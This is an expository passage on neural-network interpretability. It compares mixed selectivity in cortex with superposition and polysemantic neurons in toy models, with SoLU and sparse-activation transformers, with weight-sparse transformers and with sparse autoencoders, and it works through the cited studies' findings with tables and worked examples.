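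Neurons in prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, often respond very differently. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that their activity depended on several aspects of the task at once. The researchers could still read each aspect from the whole population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity had fewer dimensions, which suggests that the mixing is useful.

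The usual explanation is that mixing lets a simple readout perform more tasks. Suppose a later neuron should fire if a picture contains a dog or a car but not both. The table shows the activities of a dog unit, a car unit and a third unit that fires only when both are present.

| Picture | Dog unit | Car unit | Combination unit | Dog + car − 2 × combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
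| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of the dog and car units alone can do this. If the dog and the car each push the sum above a threshold that an empty picture does not reach, both together push it higher still. Of the 16 ways to sort the four pictures into "fire" and "stay silent", a readout with a threshold can produce 14 from the two single-source units and all 16 once it also has the combination unit.

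The advantage comes from nonlinear mixing. A unit that adds dog and car signals would not help, because its activity is a weighted sum of the activity of separate dog and car units. But a code dominated by combinations represents a dog beside a car quite differently from a dog alone, so learning about one may not carry over to the other.

Zhou and Klindt's theorems assume that labels depend only on weighted sums of the sources, so no label requires a combination unit. Many judgements about language do depend on combinations. For example, "not bad" means something other than the sum of "not" and "bad". We could count each useful combination as a source, and a unit for it would then be single-source. But that would greatly increase the number of sources, and a layer would be more likely to run out of units.

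### Preferred axes in different brains and networks

Another way to look for meaningful units is to compare systems that learned separately. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, two brains could hold the same information while their individual neurons had little in common. Rotating one population's activity would then not change, on average, how well its neurons matched the other's. If rotation makes the match worse, the original axes are not arbitrary.

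Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed tests sensitive to such axes. They found that brains and artificial networks favoured certain axes in both vision and hearing, and that the axes of networks trained on natural inputs resembled those of sensory cortex. These results are good evidence against arbitrary mixing, but they do not establish that each axis stands for one concept, because two systems could both favour axes that mix the same concepts.

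Zhou and Klindt tried to connect shared axes with interpretability. They reasoned that if two systems have each recovered the true sources, a unit that follows one source should have a counterpart in the other system. They could not observe the true sources in real data, so they used two scores. The Mechanistic Interpretability Score estimates, without human judges, how well someone could predict a unit's response to new inputs from examples of what drives it. The Maximum Matching Unit score is the unit's highest absolute correlation with any unit in the other system. If they are right, units with high interpretability scores should also have high matching scores.

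| Systems compared | Inputs | Relation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four vision networks | 50,000 photographs | Positive for all 12 directed pairs |
| GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama-1.1B | 100,000 common words, one at a time | Positive but weaker |
| 110 neurons in one macaque, matched to 58 in another | 3,200 images | r = 0.158, p = 0.099 |
| The 58 neurons, matched to the 110 | The same images | r = 0.135, p = 0.312 |

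The vision networks give the clearest support. The two correlations for macaque inferotemporal cortex are in the predicted direction, but neither is statistically significant, and interpretability would account for less than 3% of the variation in matching. The samples were also small, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.19 with 110 neurons, or about 0.26 with 58, to be significant at the 5% level. The recordings are therefore compatible with a modest relationship or with none.

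A positive correlation could also arise for simpler reasons. A noisy neuron in the brain is harder to interpret and less correlated with any other neuron, whether or not it follows a single source. Artificial networks don't have this problem, but their most interpretable units may respond to obvious features that almost any network would learn.

The test on language models is even narrower. Zhou and Klindt examined only the MLP neurons in the last block and gave the models single words without context. Their test therefore cannot detect a neuron for a concept that takes a phrase to express, or show that a neuron responds differently to the same word in different sentences.

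### Predicting brain responses to language

Some of the newest comparisons use sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into a few active features. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used these features to predict the brain responses of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences. The responses were recorded with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels. The researchers gave the same sentences to Google's Gemma 2 2B, averaged each feature's activity over a sentence, and fitted a weighted sum of the features to each voxel's response. They also included surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the words a lower probability.

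Features from the better of two sparse autoencoders predicted the voxels about as well as the model's residual stream did. The first analysis used an average of 18 features per voxel. Many of the same features recurred across people. For instance, a feature for descriptions of places and scenes helped predict 156 of 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, always with a negative weight. The features selected for another group of voxels concerned people, relationships and emotions. Voxels matching this profile were concentrated near a region associated with reasoning about other people's thoughts.

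The autoencoder had learned its features in order, from general to specific. The 128 most general features, 0.4% of the total, accounted for most of the success in predicting responses in the brain's language areas. This may reflect how the brain organizes language. But coarse measurements could also favour general features, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge, and a single voxel covers hundreds of thousands of neurons.

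The method is too coarse to test for single-concept neurons. Suppose one voxel contains a neuron that responds to dogs and another that responds to cars, while a second voxel contains two neurons that each respond to both at half strength. The two voxels would have the same total response to dogs and the same total response to cars, so the same features would predict them equally well.

The method that selects features for each voxel is designed to keep only a few, so their small number isn't evidence of a sparse neural code either. The residual stream predicted the responses about as well, so the fit does not depend on dividing the model's activity into sparse features. The fit shows that the model and the brain carry some of the same information about a sentence, and the features make that information easier to identify.

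## A toy network that packs sparse features together

The proofs that each source gets its own unit assume that the network has enough units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks with too few units and found that sparser sources were more likely to share a unit. This result directly challenges the argument from cortex.

The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, which seemed to be the norm in language models. A model can usefully know about many rare things, and may know about people who come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would be idle nearly all the time. A space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles than exactly at right angles, so a network could give each rare feature its own direction, spread over several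 neurons, and tolerate some interference between the directions. Each neuron would then respond to many features.

### The model and its loss

The toy network receives a list x of n features, which play the role of sources. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

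h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction W_i that stores feature i in the hidden layer. To read the feature back, the output layer matches h with the same direction, adds a bias b_i and applies the ReLU. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i matters.

In the first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five hidden units, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and at high sparsity all the features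 did.

The ReLU prevents many errors when only one feature is active. If feature i has the value 1, the output for an absent feature j is ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j), which should be zero. The ReLU removes any negative overlap, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps too. Most of the remaining errors occur when several features are active at once, which quickly becomes rare as features get sparser.

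### Two features in one unit

Suppose again that a dog and a car each appear independently in 10% of pictures, but the network has only one hidden unit. It can set the unit's activity to dog minus car, then read positive activity as a dog and negative activity as a car.

| Picture | Activity | Output for dog and car | Squared error | Share if each appears 10% of the time | Share if each appears 90% of the time |
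|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 81% | 1% |
| Dog only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| Car only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1% | 81% |
| Average error, shared unit | | | | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Average error, unit for the dog only | | | | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The shared unit fails only when the dog and the car are both present, because they cancel. If each appears with probability p, the average error is 2p². Using the unit only for the dog and always guessing the average for the car gives an error of p(1 − p), so sharing is better when p is below one third. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same code but compares it with guessing zero for the missing feature, so its break-even point is one half.

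When the features are present 90% of the time, sharing a unit gives a much larger error with this readout than using the unit for the dog. Even with the best output weights and biases for such frequent features, a unit that carries the difference has an error of at least 0.09, the same as the unit for the dog.

The shared unit is polysemantic, but its positive activity tracks one feature and its negative activity tracks another. An audit that treats the two poles as separate units, as Cammarata's does, would therefore count it as two single-concept units. The code also relies on negative activity, and firing rates cannot be negative.

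Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying how often the features appeared and how important the second feature was relative to the first. The networks either left out the second feature, gave it the unit to itself or stored it in a shared unit. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. In a simplified calculation, the best solution jumped from one arrangement to another, a jump the researchers compare to a phase change in physics.

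In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found another arrangement. When both features are frequent and important, the unit stores them in the same direction with nearly equal weights, so its activity doesn't distinguish a dog from a car. Frequent features don't guarantee a single-source unit either.

### Five features in two dimensions

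The network had two hidden units and five features of varying importance. When all five features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

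A version with on-off features shows how the pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves 0.31 for each neighbour. Making the directions 1.2 times as long and adding a bias of −0.45 brings the neighbours to zero and the active feature to 1.

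The network makes errors when two features are active at once. If they are neighbours, it outputs 1.45 for each instead of 1. If they are not, it outputs zero for both and 0.45 for the absent feature between them.

Rotating all five directions together does not change the network's output, so no orientation relative to the hidden units is better than another. No rotation can produce single-feature units, because a unit's axis can be at right angles to at most one of the five directions. Each unit therefore responds to at least four features.

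To measure how much space a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each in a pentagon has 2/5, so the five together use exactly two dimensions. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the values clustered at such fractions. The researchers suspect that this tidy geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model.

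*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the same quantity as a limited resource to be divided among features. In its model, the most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Sharing helps only if the features have higher kurtosis than a bell curve. The high kurtosis that Olshausen and Field used to recognize a sparse code in their work on V1 therefore favours mixed units in this model.

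These calculations assume independent features, but concepts in text are often related. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features always appear together, training placed each pair at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. When there was too little room and the features were less sparse, each pair merged into a single direction. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions. If language models behave similarly, most concepts that share a neuron should rarely occur together.

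### When hidden activity cannot be negative

The version closest to cortex also applies a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the individual units now matter, and it keeps their activity non-negative. Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five units. The solutions varied between training runs, so they trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss.

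| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units with several features | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the intermediate rows, the same network contains both kinds of unit. In the last row, each feature activates two of the five units, which form exactly ten pairs. Any two features share at most one unit, so an active feature produces at most a half-strength reading for any other feature, and a negative bias can remove that reading. The features and the unit activity are both sparse and non-negative, but no unit responds to only one feature.

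This variant has a weakness that is relevant to the proofs. If the hidden units have biases, training makes the biases positive, so the units stay above zero and behave as if there were no ReLU. Positive biases add the same constant offset that penalizes mixed codes in Whittington and colleagues' theorem, but the offset adds no penalty here because the loss does not include activity.

Elhage and colleagues therefore also studied a task that requires the hidden ReLU. The network had 40 hidden neurons and had to output the absolute values of 100 features that could be positive or negative. Each neuron handled one feature when features were frequent, but several when they were sparse. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, so an audit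 of only those activations would make the neuron seem more selective than it is.

### Mixed units without a shortage

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. If one unit carries dog plus car and another carries dog minus car, both units mix the two features, but the features' directions are still at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and their values can be recovered, not by how individual neurons respond.

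Chance can also produce mixed units. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network with at least as many hidden units as features. They showed it one feature at a time and penalized the sum of the absolute activities. At the start, each feature has small random weights on all the units. Training for accurate reconstruction increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature relies on a single unit.

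In a network of m units, two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same unit. Half the time those weights have opposite signs, and the unit can then represent both features without error, one in its positive direction and the other in its negative direction. For n features, this predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic units. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic units in a network of 256 units, and still four in a network of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed well with the formula. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes this polysemanticity as stable but not necessary for good performance.

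One reader objected that the result probably depends on never showing two features together, because a shared unit would cause errors if they appeared at once. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The one-unit example supports both points, since moving the dog and the car to separate units would reduce the error by 2p², which is 0.02 if each appears 10% of the time but only 0.0002 at 1%. There is therefore little training pressure to separate sparse features that share a unit by accident.

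In another comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported that a toy network with ample neurons became monosemantic when they changed its initialization and training.

The table compares four of these networks with the six conditions behind the argument from cortex. It also includes non-negative activity.

| Condition | Signed hidden layer | Non-negative hidden layer | Absolute-value task | Lecomte and colleagues |
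|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse sources | varied | varied | varied | yes |
| 2. Non-negative sources that add up | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Costly activity | no | no | no | yes |
| 4. Input preserved | yes, by importance | yes, by importance | sizes only | yes |
| 5. Enough units | no | no | no | yes |
| 6. Competition between units | no | no | no | no |
| Non-negative activity | no | yes | yes | no |

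Lecomte and colleagues' network meets five of the six conditions and still has polysemantic units. But all of these units depend on having both positive and negative activity. If activity could not be negative, features could not share a unit in this way, and if we counted each unit's positive and negative poles as separate units, each would correspond to one feature.

More recent work adds other explanations for mixed units. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes those in sparse autoencoders to features that often occur together. In the toy network, by contrast, sharing a unit increases error when the features occur together. The difference is plausible because a sparse autoencoder must limit its activity, and describing a frequent combination with one unit reduces that activity, as in Hoyer's test with double bars. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026)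 points out that the inputs that make a neuron seem to respond to several concepts may just share a word, as with the neuron that promotes "John". *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the strength of weight decay changes how much superposition a toy network develops.

Finding polysemantic neurons in a language model therefore does not show that superposition caused them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It adds that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, so their success doesn't show that superposition is present either.

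### How the toy network fits the proofs

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when features far outnumber neurons, neurons must be polysemantic because each feature can't have its own neuron. This holds only if the network stores all the features. When features are frequent, the toy network drops some of them.

Zhou and Klindt's result for single-source units assumes exactly as many units as sources. The toy network has fewer units than sources, so it either loses some sources altogether or makes occasional errors on more of them. The two results are consistent once we fix the number of units. With two units, the best code represents the dog and the car separately and makes no errors. With only one unit, sharing it between the dog and the car is better than dropping one of them if both are rare.

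Energy use also matters. The table gives the average squared activity, as in the earlier example, for a dog and a car that each appear in 10% of pictures.

| Code | Units | Average error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per source | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One unit for the dog only | 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Shared unit, signs allowed | 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Shared unit with an offset of 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.18 |

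When activity can be negative, a shared unit uses slightly less energy than separate units, because the dog and the car cancel when both are present. Keeping the shared unit non-negative requires an offset, which multiplies its energy by more than six. Suppose we add the energy, multiplied by some weight, to the error. With a single non-negative unit, reserving it for the dog becomes better than sharing it once the weight exceeds about 0.065. If activity can be negative, the weight has to exceed about 0.88. A modest energy penalty can therefore favour a single-source unit even when units are scarce, but the network then no longer represents the other source.

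The effect of penalizing activity also depends on whether the penalty applies to the squares of the activities or to their sum. The code that assigns each feature a pair of units needs no offsets. If the squares of the two activities add up to 1, a feature that appears alone has the same total squared activity as it would with its own unit. Penalizing the squares therefore does little to discourage this code when features rarely coincide. The sum of the activities, however, rises from 1 to 1.41. Elhage and colleagues report that penalizing this sum removes superposition from their toy networks but raises the loss. They also note that, in the biological argument for sparse codes, energy use is expected to grow no faster than in proportion to the firing rate, which is closer to the sum than to the squares.

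An ordinary transformer computes every neuron for every token, so unlike cortex, it saves nothing when a neuron is silent. Elhage and colleagues suggest that sharing neurons between features would probably lose its advantage if a network computed only its active neurons, because it could then replace each shared neuron with several dedicated ones without doing more computation. Mixture-of-experts models already save computation by skipping whole blocks of neurons.

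## Language models built to have sparse activity

Training can leave most of a transformer's neurons inactive for any given token, even without an explicit penalty on activity. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the active neurons in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. Before training, about half the neurons in each MLP block had outputs above zero for a given token, as expected from random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, and no layer exceeded 12%.

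Individual neurons were also selective. In one layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of the neurons were active for fewer than 10% of the tokens, though every neuron was active for some. T5 therefore has both population and lifetime sparseness, although nobody designed it to have either.

To test whether this sparseness comes from structure in the data, Li and colleagues trained image models on photographs with random labels and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. Random pixels contain no edges or objects, so a network can become sparse without finding any.

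Li and colleagues trace the sparseness to the start of training, when each neuron's output weights are random and its contribution to the output is only noise. If the network should output y, and neuron i has activation h_i and output weights v_i, the expected squared error is

½ Σ_i h_i² E‖v_i‖² + ½ ‖y‖²,

where E‖v_i‖² is the average squared length of the output weights. The first term has the same form as the energy cost in Whittington and colleagues' theorems. Training therefore starts by reducing every positive activation, and Li and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

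In this limited sense, activity is penalized in an ordinary transformer. But the proof applies only while the output weights are random, before the network has learned anything that must be preserved. At that stage the penalty can silence neurons, whereas the theorems require the code to still represent every source.

Most later models use other activation functions. GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, turns an input of −1 into about −0.16, so its output is rarely exactly zero. Developers seem to have made such changes to improve performance. Li and colleagues' image model classified 47.78% of images correctly with GeLU and 47.58% with ReLU, a small difference that is unrelated to what the neurons represent.

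### The softmax linear unit

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead chose an activation function to make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from the fact that GeLU is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on one neuron's input. They replaced it with a softmax over all the neurons in the block:

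SoLU(x)_k = x_k · exp(x_k) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

Each neuron's input x_k is multiplied by its share of the softmax, and the shares add up to 1. The table shows the effect on four neurons. Its last column gives the values after LayerNorm, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

| Inputs | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
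| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.90, 0.02, 1.90, 0.02) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

Large inputs suppress small ones, and a strong input to a single neuron passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread over several neurons becomes weaker, which creates an incentive during training to put each feature on its own neuron.

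SoLU makes units compete more crudely than Olshausen and Field's model does, because every neuron inhibits every other, not just those with overlapping patterns. A neuron for dogs and a neuron for cars would roughly halve each other's activation whenever both appeared, even though neither concept accounts for the evidence for the other.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. With LayerNorm added after SoLU, models with up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

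Elhage and colleagues had people rate how interpretable neurons were. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages with the strongest activations highlighted, and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of them. The raters were some of the paper's authors, but they did not know which model a neuron came from. They rated 60 neurons from each model, at five model sizes.

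In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed with the ordinary activation function and about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two models of that size, so competition between neurons may explain only part of the gain.

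LayerNorm also creates a problem for interpretation. In the table, SoLU's output for the weak input (1, 1, 0, 0) is less than a fifth of its output for (4, 4, 0, 0), but after LayerNorm the two are identical. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore pass through SoLU as small activations, which LayerNorm enlarges when no neuron has a large one. Someone who looked only at the large activations would miss the feature.

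To look for features hidden in small activations, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the idea that other features pass through in small activations. Elhage and colleagues also treat the performance penalty, and its disappearance with LayerNorm, as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But LayerNorm may have helped for other reasons, since they originally added it to make training easier.

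The researchers later became more pessimistic about the rating because it ignores a neuron's weaker activations. The rise from 35% to 60% shows that more neurons had an easily recognized main concept, but not that each had only one concept.

### When one neuron does better with two features

Anthropic researchers also tried much stricter limits on activity, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Such a code cannot represent a feature with a combination of neurons, so it rules out superposition. Yet *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off.

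Suppose a text is about a dog, a car, a tree or a door, each equally often, and the next token always names that thing. The network has one neuron and predicts one set of probabilities when the neuron is on and another when it is off. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct token. The table also shows the squared error, summed over the four possible tokens.

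| Neuron is on for | Probability of the correct token | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 1 for dog, 1/3 for the others | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Dog and car | 1/2 for everything | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If the neuron responds only to dogs, the network predicts the dog token with probability 1 when it is correct and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over the other three tokens. The four tokens are equally likely, so the average cross-entropy is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron responds to dogs and cars, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training on cross-entropy therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, whereas squared error is the same for both.

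The gap grows as the features become rarer. With n equally common features, a neuron that responds to k of them gives a cross-entropy of

(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k).

For 100 features, the loss is 4.61 without the neuron, 4.55 if it responds to one feature and 3.91 if it responds to 50. Responding to half the features therefore reduces the loss about 12 times as much as responding to one. The squared error is 1 − 2/n whether the neuron responds to one of the n features, n − 1 of them or any number in between. A single-feature neuron is best only when its feature is common enough, for instance when half of all texts are about dogs. Sparse sources, which the theory of cortex relies on, are therefore an obstacle to single-feature neurons here.

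The counterexample also depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons, one could respond to the dog, one to the car and one to the tree, while no activity could represent the door, and the cross-entropy would be zero. Allowing only one active neuron makes a shortage more likely, because a layer of m neurons then has only m + 1 possible states. The counterexample shows that sparse activity does not guarantee single-concept neurons, but it does not rule them out in a wide layer that allows several neurons to be active.

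Bricken and colleagues went further and judged that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models, because such models train on cross-entropy. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are trained to minimize squared error after the language model has finished training.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

A more recent experiment combined very sparse activity with a wide layer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP block applies ReLU, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the main model, K is 8 and each block has 8,192 neurons, so about 0.1% of the neurons are active for any token.

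To score the neurons, the researchers had another language model describe what the examples that most strongly activated a neuron had in common. That model then used only the description to sort 20 new examples, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The score is the share it sorted correctly, averaged over 100 neurons. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per block | Limit on active neurons | Score |
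|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, dense activity | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse activity | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

This is the best direct evidence that sparse activity makes neurons easier to interpret. Extra width alone raised the score only slightly, and the difference between the last two rows is far larger than the uncertainty in either. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found that each responded to a recognizable concept, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

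The scoring still gives more weight to strong activations, because the active examples were sampled in proportion to their strength. But small activations are less able to carry hidden features in the sparse model than in SoLU, because all but eight neurons are exactly zero and no normalization step between the neurons and their output weights enlarges small activations.

The model also meets more of the conditions behind the argument from cortex than an ordinary transformer does. Its activations are non-negative, its neurons compete to be among the eight that can be active at once, and the layer is wide for such simple text. The model has no penalty on the size of activations, only this strict limit on their number. It also needs to preserve only the information that helps predict the next token, not its whole input.

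Limiting the number of active neurons made predictions worse, but adding neurons could compensate. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^−0.038 × K^−0.015, where M is the width of the MLP block relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires a block about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. The main sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss.

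Korznikov and colleagues then compressed one of the sparse blocks by training a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. They compared which neurons in the two blocks were active together. About 150 neurons in the original block accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical neuron in the small block. One neuron in the small block combined features for body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon".

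This resembles the toy network, in which a shortage of units made features share them, but the features here came from training on real sentences. It also happened under squared error, so cross-entropy is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. But the small block lacked both the limit on activity and the extra neurons, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Testing a narrow block with a strict limit would help to separate the two.

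The main uncertainty is whether these results hold at larger scale. Children's stories involve far fewer concepts than general text, and Korznikov and colleagues note that their model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. In a larger model, 8,192 neurons might again be too few, and SoLU's gains were smaller in the largest model tested.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activity

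A model can also have sparse weights, meaning that most of its weights are zero. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes this from sparse activity. A model can have either without the other, because a neuron with three incoming connections could be active for every token, and one with thousands could be inactive for nearly all of them.

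In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only one weight in a thousand was nonzero. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. They also limited activity mildly, keeping the largest quarter of activations at each location by absolute value, so activations could be negative.

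Limiting the number of nonzero weights can favour neurons that each read a single signal, even when penalising squared weights does not. Suppose two neurons read a dog signal and a car signal. If each neuron reads one signal, they need two nonzero weights, both equal to 1. If they mix the signals by a 45-degree rotation, they need four weights of size 0.71. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, but the mixed code uses twice as many connections. The advantage of separate neurons does not depend on non-negative activity or a penalty on energy use, but it does require the signals to arrive separately. Neurons reading already mixed signals might need more connections to separate them.

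Gao and colleagues mainly measured the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They designed 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training data.

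One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The second neuron resembles Olshausen and Field's signed units for an edge and its reverse, since its positive and negative values represent different but closely related things.

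Only some units in this circuit were monosemantic across the whole training set. For harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues found that some limit on activity helped, but too strict a limit worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. Sparse weights also made activity in the residual stream sparser, even without a direct limit on it.

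The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights poorly. Setting more weights to zero reduced performance when the total number of weights was fixed. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights performed better and had smaller circuits, but models were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

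Later work tested whether individual connections also have clear roles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the removal changed the predictions, and tested that rule on new text. In a sparse model trained on children's stories, 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights passed their strictest test, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and training text. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% passed. Sparse training helped, but most nonzero weights still had no reliable short description.

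The small circuits may be misleading. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same method for extracting circuits found one of about 30 units for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In another circuit, a unit that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names instead. These failures concern the extraction method, not the sparse training, but they make a small circuit weak evidence about what a unit does in the full model.

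Removing weights after training takes much less computation than training with sparse weights, but it may not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image models, then trained the models further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognizing particular kinds of object contained slightly more units than before. Zhang removed a much smaller share of the weights than Gao and colleagues did, and from a different kind of model, so the two results are not directly comparable. They may differ because the units in Zhang's models had already acquired their roles before the weights became sparse.

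## Sparse autoencoders: sparse coding applied to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder learns a sparse code for a trained language model's activations without changing the model. It represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, as Olshausen and Field did with image patches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the two methods as the same mathematical template applied to different data. Interpretability researchers call the dictionary's units features, and each feature's pattern is a direction in activation space.

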